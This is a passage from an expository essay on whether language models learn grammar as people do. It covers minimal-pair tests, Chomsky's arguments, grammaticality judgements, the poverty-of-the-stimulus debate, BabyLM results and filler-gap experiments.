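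Averages can also hide the cases that matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two theories of reading agree about 990 sentences out of a thousand and disagree about ten. A model that gets the 990 right and the ten wrong scores 99%, but fails on every sentence that could distinguish the theories. Shah and colleagues point out that the fit also depends on the assumptions that connect a model's output to a human measurement. A strong fit using one measure, such as surprisal, distances between a network's internal activities, or the model's written answers, may disappear with another. Kuribayashi and colleagues, for example, reached a different verdict on large models when they took surprisal from a different layer.

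Shah and colleagues recommend comparing models that differ in one respect at a time, and the most informative studies here did roughly that. Oh and colleagues varied the amount of training and the length of text a model could see, and Linsley and colleagues changed what a network attended to. Researchers can learn from such comparisons which features of a system make it more like a person. Futrell and Mahowald accept that researchers still have to work out how to compare systems as different as brains and transformers. They add that parts of the transformer have turned out to be closer than expected to existing theories of working memory in reading, a lead that researchers could follow up with experiments.

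On this evidence, Norvig's claim is reasonable for poor and middling systems. When no system could predict text or recognise objects well, getting better at either task tended to make a system a better model of people. The best systems today are well past the point where that was true, so their success is weaker evidence that they work as we do. Oh and Schuler conclude that psychologists should not assume the largest available language model is the best one for studying readers. In their data, the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, predicted readers better than the larger versions did.

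## Test sentences that isolate grammar

A system can often predict the next word from the topic and neighbouring words, so its average score on ordinary text reveals little about whether it has learned grammar. Researchers test for a grammatical rule by comparing sentences designed to differ in that rule and as little else as possible. Norvig said only that in a successful system "something is working right". These tests can show whether that includes grammar.

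### Colorless green ideas

The most famous pair of test sentences comes from Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, but people read the first aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence and the second like a list of unrelated words. They also find the first much easier to remember. Chomsky made the same point with "I saw a fragile ___". A speaker may never have come across *whale* or *of* in that position, but knows immediately which one is grammatical.

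Chomsky inferred that a statistical model must rule out both of his sentences equally. Pereira pointed out in *Formal grammar and information theory* that this inference rests on an unstated assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to whatever it has not seen. That is true of raw counts but not of smoothed ones. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had already devised a form of smoothing, which Good published in 1953.

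The model that found the first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second was very simple. It predicted each word from the previous word alone, by way of 16 word classes that it derived from newspaper text without anyone labelling them. If x is the previous word, y the next word and c a class, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | c), summed over the 16 classes

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a direct table of word pairs needs 100 million probabilities, while this model needs 320,000. It can therefore learn that words like *green* tend to come before words like *ideas*, even if that pair never appeared in its training text. Norvig's simpler model, which had no classes, also gave the first sentence the higher probability.

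These results refute the claim that a statistical model must treat the two sentences alike, but not Chomsky's broader conclusion that being grammatical is different from being probable. He predicted that if all word sequences of a given length were ranked by probability, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be scattered throughout the list. The pair is also an easy test. The first sentence has a familiar order (adjective, adjective, noun, verb, adverb), and the second reverses it. A model that uses only the previous word as context can tell them apart, so passing is little evidence that a model has learned sentence structure.

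### Agreement at any distance

Chomsky's argument against word chains is stronger. In a footnote he considers strings of the form "the man who … are here", where the dots stand for a verb phrase of any length. Suppose the verb phrase is longer than the n words a model can process at a time. The first n words could begin a grammatical sentence ("the man who … is here") and the last n could end one ("the people who … are here"). No stretch of n words contains both *man* and *are*, so the model can't detect the error. The same thing happens in Norvig's example with fifty *evers*.

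Chomsky claimed in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) that such models come no closer to matching an English grammar as n increases. Longer contexts improve the predictions, as they did in Jurafsky and Martin's newspaper models, but for any n, the model can't distinguish some ungrammatical sentences from grammatical ones.

A finite-state machine, which is a slightly more powerful device, can handle this kind of agreement. It moves between a fixed number of internal states as it produces words, and one of those states could record that the subject was singular. Norvig notes that such a machine gets all his *ever* sentences right. Chomsky's stronger argument rules out these machines too. English has pairs of words that depend on each other, such as *if* and *then* or *either* and *or*. A speaker can put a whole sentence between the two words of a pair, and that sentence may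 contain another pair. The pairs have to close in the reverse order of their opening.

A simplified language shows the difficulty. Its only sentences are some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. If a machine with 100 states reads each of the 101 strings of 0 to 100 *a*s, it must end up in the same state after at least two of them. Suppose this happens after 40 *a*s and after 70. The machine has to accept 40 *b*s after 40 *a*s, so it also accepts 40 *b*s after 70 *a*s, which is wrong. Adding states only moves the failure to longer strings.

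Strictly speaking, this also applies to many of today's models. A transformer with a fixed limit on how much text it can take in is a Markov chain with an enormous n, and enough *evers* would push the subject past that limit. But the limits are now so long that the sentence would have to be the length of a book. Chomsky replied to a similar point that a grammar which caps the length of sentences becomes a useless list. That is a fair objection to a table of word sequences, but a transformer doesn't store its predictions as a table. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a transformer has learned a general rule for agreement, and we need tests to find out.

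### Why raw probability misleads

Checking whether a model gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones doesn't isolate grammar, for the reason Chomsky gave. In an example Futrell and Mahowald cite, GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

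Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turn this into a theory. A speaker has a message m, and either puts it into words correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and both values of g

Suppose that errors are rare, with probability ε, and about equally likely for every message. A correct sentence then has roughly the probability of its message, while a version with one error has that probability multiplied by ε and a constant. In logarithms,

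log P(correct) ≈ log P(m)

log P(with one error) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

Subtracting one sentence's log probability from the other's cancels the probability of the message they share. In an invented example, one message has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, another has 2⁻⁴⁵, and an error divides the probability by 2¹⁰. The common message with an error then has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, which is 32 times that of the rare message without one. But within each message, the correct version is 1,024 times as probable as the faulty one. In a real case, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth seldom talk about several moons.

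This is the reasoning behind a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test. Hu and colleagues checked their theory on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a pair were correlated, as they should be if both depend on the message. The difference between the two probabilities also correlated with how much better people rated the grammatical sentence.

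When the team mixed all the English sentences together, the models' scores separated good sentences from bad ones poorly. A randomly chosen good sentence outscored a randomly chosen bad one at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency, where chance would give 50%. In the minimal pairs, the models gave the good sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. The two figures are on the same scale, so pairing the sentences seems to have helped less than one might expect from the theory.

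Evelina Leivada and colleagues object to relying on pairs. They argue that people can judge a sentence without seeing a partner for it, so if a model needs one, "this already counts as an inherent discrepancy from humans". Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit the system, and that nobody should measure a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube. Their theory also explains why even a speaker with perfect grammar would produce overlapping probabilities for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, since some perfectly good messages are very rare. This supports using minimal pairs to detect grammatical knowledge. But Leivada and colleagues are right that a probability isn't a judgement, because people who judge "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" can set aside how unlikely it is.

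### The keys to the cabinet

The standard example of a minimal pair matches "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" with the same sentence using *is*. The experimenter gives the model the words up to *cabinet* and compares the probabilities it assigns to *are* and *is*. The words before the verb are identical, so the topic can't favour either sentence.

One pair isn't enough, though, because a model that always favoured *are* would pass. Experimenters therefore cross two subjects with two verbs, in what they call a 2 × 2 design. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

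| Beginning | *is* | *are* |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| The keys to the cabinet | 0.06 | 0.24 |

A model that favoured whichever verb is more common in English would favour the same verb in both rows. So would a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, since *cabinet* is singular in both. A table of word sequences also gives identical rows unless it covers at least five words, because the sequence from *keys* to *are* is five words long. Adding words between the noun and the verb makes tables of longer sequences fail too. Comparing values down a column holds the verb constant, which removes the effect of its frequency.

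A model could still get these four sentences right by using a shortcut, such as matching the verb to the first noun. That shortcut would fail on "According to the owners, the key to the cabinets is", where the first and nearest nouns are both plural and only the subject is singular. Testing for each new shortcut that someone thinks of requires new sentences.

Futrell and Mahowald report GPT-2's results on a set of sentences with this design. It always gave the right verb the higher probability when the subject was plural, and did so in 79% of cases when the subject was singular. People got 85% right on the same task. If the singular and plural cases count equally, GPT-2 scored about 90% overall, so comparing only its 79% with the human 85% understates its performance.

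Comparing down the columns shows that *is* was more probable after a singular subject than after a plural one in every case, and *are* was more probable after a plural subject in 95% of cases. So even in the singular sentences that GPT-2 got wrong, the subject had raised the probability of *is*, but not by enough to overcome whatever else favoured *are*.

These tests of agreement are now of historical interest, because today's chatbots write page after page of English and hardly ever get a verb wrong. Hu and colleagues' 80% figure came from testing GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, on many constructions besides agreement. Many of the test sentences were implausible ones generated from templates, so the figure doesn't measure how often a current model makes grammatical mistakes when it writes. Researchers have used the same method on rarer constructions, including questions with a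 phrase moved to the front, where the amount and kind of training text matter more.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A system can pass every test its designers thought of and still have learned the wrong rule. Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed this in 2018 with recurrent networks they trained to turn statements into questions. Most simple examples fit two rules, moving the first *is* or moving the *is* of the main clause. Both rules turn "The boy is hungry" into "Is the boy hungry?" Only the second gives the correct question for "The boy who is hungry is nearby", the statement behind the questions that Berwick et al. discussed.

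In Futrell and Mahowald's summary, the networks learned a rule based on word order rather than sentence structure. Anyone who had tested them only on simple sentences would have concluded that they had mastered English questions. But in 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data with a more realistic objective, and those models learned the structural rule. So the shortcut depended on the training objective and wasn't an inevitable result of learning from examples.

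Passing a minimal-pair test is therefore good evidence only that a model isn't using the shortcuts the test sentences rule out. This matters for Norvig's argument because a product can work even if its model relies on a shortcut. Researchers can also check for shortcuts by altering a network's internal states and seeing whether its output changes as it should if the network uses the supposed rule.

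### Asking for a judgement

Linguists normally find out what people know about grammar by asking them whether sentences sound right. In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada did the same with three language models and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards saying yes.

Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued the same year that asking a model about a sentence is no substitute for measuring the probabilities it assigns. Answering "Is this sentence grammatical?" requires knowing what *grammatical* means and how to answer questions, as well as the grammar itself. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word *grammatical*. It could have learned as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer. Futrell and Mahowald add that a formal set of rules, which many linguists have used to represent grammatical knowledge, couldn't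 answer a question in English either.

In 2024, Hu, Levy and others tested key constructions from the dispute and found that models' probabilities agreed with human judgements. Leivada and her colleagues replied that this applied an easier standard to models than to people. According to Lupyan, a co-author of the study, GPT-4 was also better than people at explicitly judging whether sentences were grammatical. He notes that models trained only to predict text seem unable to give such judgements, even though their surprisals reflect grammaticality. A bad answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, but it is much stronger evidence when it comes from a current chatbot, which has had plenty of training in answering questions.

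In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, a newer kind of model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The model handled "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" reasonably well. The sentence means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. They then told the model to pretend that *glart* could mean a group of alien creatures or the action of pleasing, and asked about "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts". The model called this grammatical, although it has one *glarts* too many, and said the same of a version with three too many.

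An invented word is a good idea, since no model can have found the answer in a linguistics article. But the question is confusing even to Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists. They say they weren't sure how to answer it, because the prompt doesn't specify whether *glart* takes an object or whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. For their 2026 reply, they tried the question on the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude and judged both answers excellent. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues wanted and explained how it might change if *glart* worked differently from *please*. This was an informal check, and the five-word string they quote isn't one that Murphy and colleagues published, so it only roughly repeats the original test.

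Murphy and colleagues also gave o3-mini 16 sentences to judge. It correctly rejected all 11 that they considered ungrammatical, but wrongly rejected three of the five they considered grammatical. It therefore got 13 right, compared with the 11 it would have got by rejecting every sentence. The wrongly rejected sentences included "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which many English speakers would also reject, and "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is something like a prize or a pet. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that they had no human scores for comparison.

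Human scores would have been especially useful for another item, "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have". The model didn't detect that this makes no sense. But people also tend to accept such sentences at first, which is why linguists call them illusions, so the mistake could equally count as a similarity to humans.

Other researchers have had better results from asking models about grammar directly. Gašper Beguš and his team at Berkeley asked several versions of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 to analyse and diagram 120 complex sentences, as Pohl reports in a university news article. Beguš concluded that the most advanced models were beginning to reflect on how language is organised as well as use it. But success at this task doesn't prove that a model uses the same knowledge when it writes. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that a model may answer questions about grammar with a different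 system from the one that produces its ordinary text. Similarly, people who have memorised a grammar book in a foreign language can often explain rules that they don't apply when they speak.

### Competence in models

Danny Fox and Roni Katzir think the problem goes deeper than the choice of test. They claim that language models have no competence apart from their performance. Katzir illustrated this with sentences like "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died". People often get lost in these, but they can often work them out with more time or a second reading. On his view, they knew the grammar all along and ran short of working memory. When a model fails, he argues, the failure comes from its knowledge, so more time won't help.

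Katzir used the older GPT-3.5 for his example because GPT-4 generally handled sentences with several nested clauses. GPT-3.5 failed to identify what the mouse did in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang", even when he told it to think a bit longer. He makes the same point about agreement errors. Networks sometimes make mistakes like those people make, but people often correct theirs when they reread the sentence.

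Futrell and Mahowald reply that researchers can draw the distinction inside a network, for example between the information in its internal states and how well a later step extracts it. They add that nobody has direct access to human competence either. Linguists infer it from what people say and how they judge sentences, and they could infer a model's competence from its behaviour in the same way.

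The second reply shows only that a model could have competence in this sense. Katzir gives the best reason to believe that people's competence differs from their performance, which is that they improve when given more time. His evidence on whether models do too is out of date. Models like o3-mini write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much effort the model puts in. An experimenter could give the same model the same difficult sentences at low and high effort. If its errors disappeared at high effort, it would meet Katzir's criterion. He might object that written reasoning is a separate process and doesn't show that the model knew the grammar all along, but the same is true of a person who works out a sentence with pencil and paper. GPT-2's agreement results already hint at a difference between competence and performance, since the subject influenced the verb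 even when the model favoured the wrong verb form.

Katzir also claims that the difference between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models. He gave GPT-4 the beginning "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether *are* or *destroys* was the better next word. It chose *are*, which is common but ungrammatical here. This pair is far from minimal, because *destroys* is also an unlikely verb for a little duck. Comparing *destroys* with *destroy* would test agreement alone. But Katzir chose an unlikely verb deliberately, since a person can see that *destroys* is grammatical even though it sounds strange. Katzir (2026) still lists both claims, as points about the models' architecture.

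GPT-4's wrong answer doesn't show that a model built on probabilities can't distinguish grammatical sentences from probable ones. When someone asks a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical, its reply depends on the probability of the answer, and the model can give "yes" a high probability even if it gives the sentence a very low one. In Lupyan's results, GPT-5 wrote grammatical nonsense as well as people did, which suggests that newer models can distinguish grammaticality from probability.

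## What can be learned from text alone

Today's models have clearly learned a great deal of grammar, mostly from text. Generative linguists have long argued that children could not learn grammar just from the speech they hear. Their argument, known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, is that this speech is compatible with too many grammars, so children must be born with something that rules most of them out.

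The conclusion is that learning the pattern requires an innate rule. A single learner that picked up the pattern without that rule, from no more input than a child gets, would refute this by providing a how-possibly explanation of the kind Suzuki and Sugawara describe. Children might still have the rule, even though learning the pattern doesn't require it. A failure is less informative, because a learner of a different design might have succeeded.

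### Questions with two verbs

The usual example is the kind of question Berwick et al. discussed, such as "Is the boy who is hungry nearby?" A child who had learned to move the first *is* instead of the main-clause *is* would say "Is the boy who hungry is nearby?" Both rules fit the simple sentences that make up nearly everything a child hears.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in steps:

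1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is finite, noisy and compatible with most of the wrong rules.
3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this.
5. So children must have biases specific to language that guide them to the correct rule.

The evidence for the third step is good. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children between three and five to ask a doll questions of this kind. The children made many mistakes, such as adding an extra *is*, but not the one that the first-*is* rule predicts. Ben Ambridge and his colleagues later found that children do occasionally make that mistake.

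The second step is harder to assess. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated that sentences favouring the correct rule make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. Xiulin Yang, Bisazza and colleagues counted 0.22% in their mixture of speech and simple writing. Even such small shares can amount to many examples. If sentences average ten words, ten million words contain a million sentences, and 0.1% of those is a thousand.

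Even if there were no such examples, children might learn the rule from indirect evidence, meaning other kinds of sentences that bear on it. The fourth step describes only what nobody has yet worked out. The fifth step is that the missing bias must be specific to language, which the first four don't establish.

### What Gold and Horning proved

People often support the fourth step with a theorem that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold imagined a learner who hears sentences from an unknown language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each one. The learner hears only correct sentences and eventually hears every sentence of the language. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a collection that includes all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

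Suppose, for example, that every sentence is a string of *a*s. An adversary repeats *a* until the learner guesses that it is the only sentence. The learner must eventually guess this, because it might be true. The adversary then adds *aa* and repeats both sentences until the learner guesses that there are exactly two, then adds *aaa*, and so on forever. Everything the adversary says fits the infinite language that contains all strings of *a*s, but the learner never settles on that language. A learner that guessed the infinite language early would fail on the finite ones instead, because no correct sentence could show that its guess was too large.

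In 1969 James Horning proved a much more encouraging result for grammars whose rules have probabilities. If such a grammar produces the sentences at random, a learner can identify it from correct sentences alone, with a probability of 1 in the long run. This is possible because the absence of a sentence is now evidence. If the guessed grammar gives *aaa* a probability of one in ten, the chance of never hearing it in 100 sentences is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so a learner who hasn't heard it by then can reject that guess.

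Neither theorem settles how children learn. The philosopher Kent Johnson showed in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (2004) that several popular claims about Gold's result are false. Gold's theorem is about collections of languages, so it can't show that any single language, such as English, is unlearnable. Any finite collection of languages is learnable in Gold's sense. A child does need some restriction on which grammars to consider, but it could come from a general preference for simplicity or from the limits of memory. Gold also required the learner to succeed against an adversary, which parents aren't, and to end with exactly the right grammar, although two adult speakers of English rarely agree about every sentence.

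Horning's learner is also unlike a child. Its search through possible grammars would take far longer than a childhood, and it starts out with two biases, a particular type of grammar and a preference among the candidates. His result shows that learning from correct sentences alone is possible in principle, but the poverty of the stimulus argument is about how much a child can learn in a few years.

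### How many words a child hears

Published estimates of how many words a child has heard by the age of five vary widely. Yang and colleagues cite ranges of 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million and 6 to 60 million. The authors of *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Imry Ziv, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir, assume 30,000 words a day and convert the training data of several models into years of childhood:

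| Model | Training data (word-pieces) | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Small BabyLM model | 10 million | 1 year |
| Larger BabyLM model | 100 million | 9 years |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion | 730 years |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | about 9 trillion | 821,250 years |

So the fluency of a large commercial model is no counterexample to the poverty argument, which concerns learning from a few tens of millions of words. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tries to close this gap by having entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard 100-million-word collection includes 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories and 20 million of film subtitles. The rest is simple encyclopedia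 articles and adult conversation. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited how often a model can reread its text, because dozens of repetitions would be implausible for a child. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the limits for the 2026 round as a billion words in total, counting repeats, for the larger track and 100 million for the smaller one.

The fourth BabyLM round, in 2026, has a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). In the previous three years, the organisers supplied only English text. The main grammar test is BLiMP, a large collection of minimal pairs on which guessing would score 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best English score on the leaderboard of 6 May 2026 as 80.75%. In the 2025 round, some of the models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP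 as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. So models can learn most of what BLiMP tests from 100 million words.

The organisers also scored the 2025 models on how closely they resemble people, using reading times, endings for invented words and the order in which children learn words. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on language tasks scored 58.3 on those tasks but only 8.4 on human-likeness, while the winner on human-likeness scored 53.2 on the tasks and 31.5 on human-likeness. A close variant of the first model scored 58.0 on the tasks but 26.7 on human-likeness, so the human-likeness score seems sensitive to small changes in training, which limits what the winners' scores can show. In the 100-million-word track, no competitor beat the organisers' baseline, which used the previous year's winning design.

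### Two rules that fit the same examples

A good BabyLM score doesn't refute the poverty argument either, because the training text may contain direct examples of the patterns in the test. Researchers need to control the training data completely to find out which rule a learner adopts when the evidence is ambiguous.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, built a miniature English with 66 words and used it to generate 120,000 training sentences like "My walrus can giggle". They trained recurrent networks to either repeat a sentence or turn it into a question. All the training questions fitted both a linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb) and a hierarchical one (move the auxiliary of the main clause). The networks saw sentences like "The newt who will sleep can confuse my yak" only in the repetition task, and were then tested on turning them into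 questions.

Futrell and Mahowald oversimplify this experiment when they report that the networks learned the linear rule. McCoy and colleagues trained 1,200 networks of six designs. In three of the designs, most networks chose the first auxiliary, but one design, a type of recurrent network with an attention mechanism, strongly preferred the main auxiliary. The other two showed little preference. Networks of the same design also differed a lot depending on their random starting parameters. When McCoy and colleagues added agreement to the language, so that *do* went with plural subjects and *does* with singular ones, all six designs became more likely to use the hierarchical rule. Agreement also depends on sentence structure, so learning one structural pattern seems to have helped with the other.

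But even the best network design got only about 13% of the new questions exactly right, so the team scored just the first word, which is enough to tell the two rules apart. In a follow-up, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen added a second task, changing verbs from the past tense to the present. Only networks that received the correct syntax tree of each sentence chose the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The researchers concluded that learning syntax as people do may require a learner with syntactic structure built in.

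In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) got a different result using the question data from that follow-up. They gave small transformers 100,000 examples and varied what the transformers had to predict. The earlier networks had been trained only to produce the question, given the statement, whereas a language model has to predict every word of both. Of the five training objectives compared, only predicting every word consistently led to hierarchical rules across all five tasks, which included German questions and passive sentences. On English questions, the transformers trained this way chose the correct auxiliary about 75% of the time on average, and some starting points led to 100%. A recurrent network without attention also learned the hierarchical rule when it had to predict every word.

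Predicting whole sentences can favour hierarchical structure because a hierarchical grammar can define a noun phrase once and reuse it everywhere, which often makes it shorter overall than a linear grammar. If only the first word of a question is needed, the linear rule "move the first auxiliary" may be simpler. Ahuja and colleagues compared the two kinds of grammar by a criterion much like Katzir's, adding the length of the grammar to the length of the data encoded with it. In one dataset the linear grammar had the lower total, and there the transformers failed to learn the hierarchical rule.

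This answers the epicycle objection much better than another high score would. Ahuja and colleagues identified a bias that might be responsible and found a case where it predicts failure. The bias is a preference for simple descriptions of whole sentences, and it isn't specific to language. But the experiment is far from a child's situation. The transformers went through the same 100,000 examples 24 times, in a toy language where a statement always came right before its question. Children rarely hear anything like that. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), networks trained on about 8.6 million word-pieces of real speech to children failed to learn the hierarchical rule.

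### Removing the evidence

Researchers can take ordinary text, rather than an invented language, and remove the examples that directly show a pattern. If a model trained on the remaining text still learns the pattern, it must have learned it from indirect evidence.

In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald tested whether language models could learn phrases like "a beautiful five days" without seeing any. Such phrases are rare, and odd because *a* normally goes with a singular noun, yet English speakers know that "a five beautiful days" is wrong. Misra and Mahowald trained transformers on the 100-million-word BabyLM collection after removing every such phrase they could detect. The models still preferred the correct form to scrambled versions more often than chance, though less often than models that had seen the phrases. Removing related expressions, such as "a few days", made the models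 worse at recognising the correct form. They seem to have learned the rare phrases partly by generalising from more common ones.

In 2024, Abhinav Patil and colleagues applied the same method to many constructions, using a Wikipedia collection of under 100 million words. For agreement, they removed training sentences in which a phrase like "to the cabinet" follows the subject, then tested the models on such sentences. Filtering reduced performance surprisingly little on most constructions, for both transformers and recurrent networks. The transformers predicted text better but generalised no better, another case of lower perplexity without better grammar.

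Neither study used mainly the patterns that generative linguists rely on for the poverty argument, at the quantities of text that matter most. Yang and colleagues tested four of those patterns together. Besides question formation, they used three restrictions that children respect by about the age of six at the latest:

- *Islands* are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
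- *Binding* limits what words like *herself* can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", *herself* has to be the girl, and *himself* would be wrong.
- *Wanna* can't always replace *want to*. "Who do you want to laugh?" doesn't become "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They removed the direct evidence from collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words. About three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech. The table gives the percentage of minimal pairs in which a model preferred the correct sentence. The counting model uses sequences of up to five words.

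| Pattern | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Counting model, 50 million | GPT-2, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 61.4 | 95.1 |
| Question formation | 55.7 | 53.8 | 56.9 | 78.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 43.1 | 77.5 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 43.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformers beat chance on all four patterns after only 10 million words, but this is a low standard because a model that merely counts short word sequences can do it too. On question formation, the most famous example in the debate, the counting model did slightly better than the transformer, so a score of 54% or 56% is hardly evidence of learning sentence structure. The results for binding are more impressive. By 50 million words the transformer was 22 points ahead of the counting model, though it had never seen a sentence that directly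 supported the rule. On islands it was 11 points ahead. The binding and island results are real but partial counterexamples to the claim that learning such patterns at all requires innate syntax.

Putting the direct evidence back made little difference. At 50 million words, the score on question formation went from 53.8% to 54.1%. This complicates the use of such failures to support the poverty argument. If the transformers had succeeded with the direct evidence and failed without it, the missing sentences would have explained the failure. Since they failed either way, they may just be poor learners of English questions from this amount of text. GPT-5.4, a commercial model, scored over 90% on every subtype of all four patterns, but its scores are not evidence about learning from 50 million words.

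Yang and colleagues also tried building biases into the networks. One version was trained on nested brackets before English, another received information about syntax trees, and a third started with a short memory that gradually lengthened. These biases improved the networks' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four patterns. This was true even of the syntax trees, the bias closest to what a generative linguist might recommend.

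### Fillers and gaps

The two sides have argued most directly over a larger set of constructions that includes islands. In "What did the plumber fix yesterday?", the word *what* is a filler, and it belongs in a gap after *fix*, where the object would normally be. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024) points out that constructions that look quite different share this relation, such as "It was the sink that the plumber fixed" and "The sink, the plumber fixed". A learner that noticed the shared relation could apply what it learned from frequent constructions to rare ones.

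Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy tested whether language models learn this relation by crossing fillers with gaps:

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know what the plumber fixed yesterday. | *I know what the plumber fixed the sink yesterday. |
| No filler | *I know that the plumber fixed yesterday. | I know that the plumber fixed the sink yesterday. |

The asterisks mark ungrammatical sentences. A model that has learned the relation should assign *yesterday* a higher probability right after *fixed* when the sentence contains *what* than when it doesn't, and should assign *the sink* a lower one. These effects should disappear inside an island, because a filler can't be linked to a gap there. Wilcox and colleagues found broadly this pattern, including in a recurrent network trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia. They argued that a learner without innate knowledge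 specific to language could learn these restrictions from the input.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir replied in 2024 that the test was too easy, because knowing the relation includes knowing its exceptions. English speakers can't normally take a question word out of just one of two joined clauses, but they can take it out of both, as in "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" Adding *Ann* after *loved* makes the sentence ungrammatical. A gap inside a subject also becomes acceptable when a second gap follows, as in Everaert et al.'s sentence about the politician. Lan and colleagues found that models mostly failed on such sentences. With Ziv, they repeated the test on eight models and 10,000 pairs of each kind. All but the Llama model preferred the ungrammatical version in the vast majority of cases, and the same seven failed on "Who did you say that loves Sue?"

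These results are a serious problem for the claim that a model has learned the whole system from about as much text as a child encounters, but they are weaker evidence that it has learned none of it. The test counts a success if *yesterday* is even slightly more probable than *Ann* after "Mary loved", a criterion that Ziv, Katzir and colleagues call extremely lenient. But the test is demanding in another way, because it compares two different words. A verb like *loved* nearly always has an object after it, so the earlier question word might make a gap much more likely without making it more likely than a name. Similarly, in GPT-2's agreement results, the subject shifted probability toward the correct verb form, but not always enough to make that form the more likely one. The four-way design could detect such partial learning.

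*Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) altered models' internal states and observed how their predictions changed. The results suggest that models may use one shared representation for common and rare constructions with gaps, as a linguist would hope. However, the models needed far more input than people do to develop it.

### Models as stand-ins for a theory

Ziv, Katzir and colleagues give a useful account of what such experiments are for. They reject Piantadosi's claim that language models are theories of human language, but they allow that a model could be a proxy for some other theory, one that attributes fewer innate biases to people than generative linguistics does and still distinguishes competence from performance. It's very hard to work out on paper what such a learner would acquire from a million sentences, but a researcher can train a network on them and see what it learns. If the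 network learns the pattern, the theory's learner might too, which weakens the poverty argument. They think a failure would strengthen it.

Their main complaint, which is fair, is that nobody has written down the theory that the networks are standing in for. A network might succeed because of some bias in its design that the theory's learner wouldn't have, and we can't check this without a theory. But the missing theory also weakens the inference from failure, because a network that fails may have faults that the theory's learner wouldn't share. The results on question formation suggest that small transformers do have such faults. The missing theory matters less when a network is used to refute a claim of necessity, since the network then doesn't have to stand in for anything.

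Ziv, Katzir and colleagues add that even such a success wouldn't settle the question, because a theory with strong innate biases could still better explain why the same patterns recur in many languages and why some conceivable patterns seem to occur in none.

### The order of learning

To refute a claim that something is necessary for learning grammar, a model only has to learn the right grammar without it. A model of children should also learn the grammar in a similar way to them, and most of the evidence suggests that language models don't.

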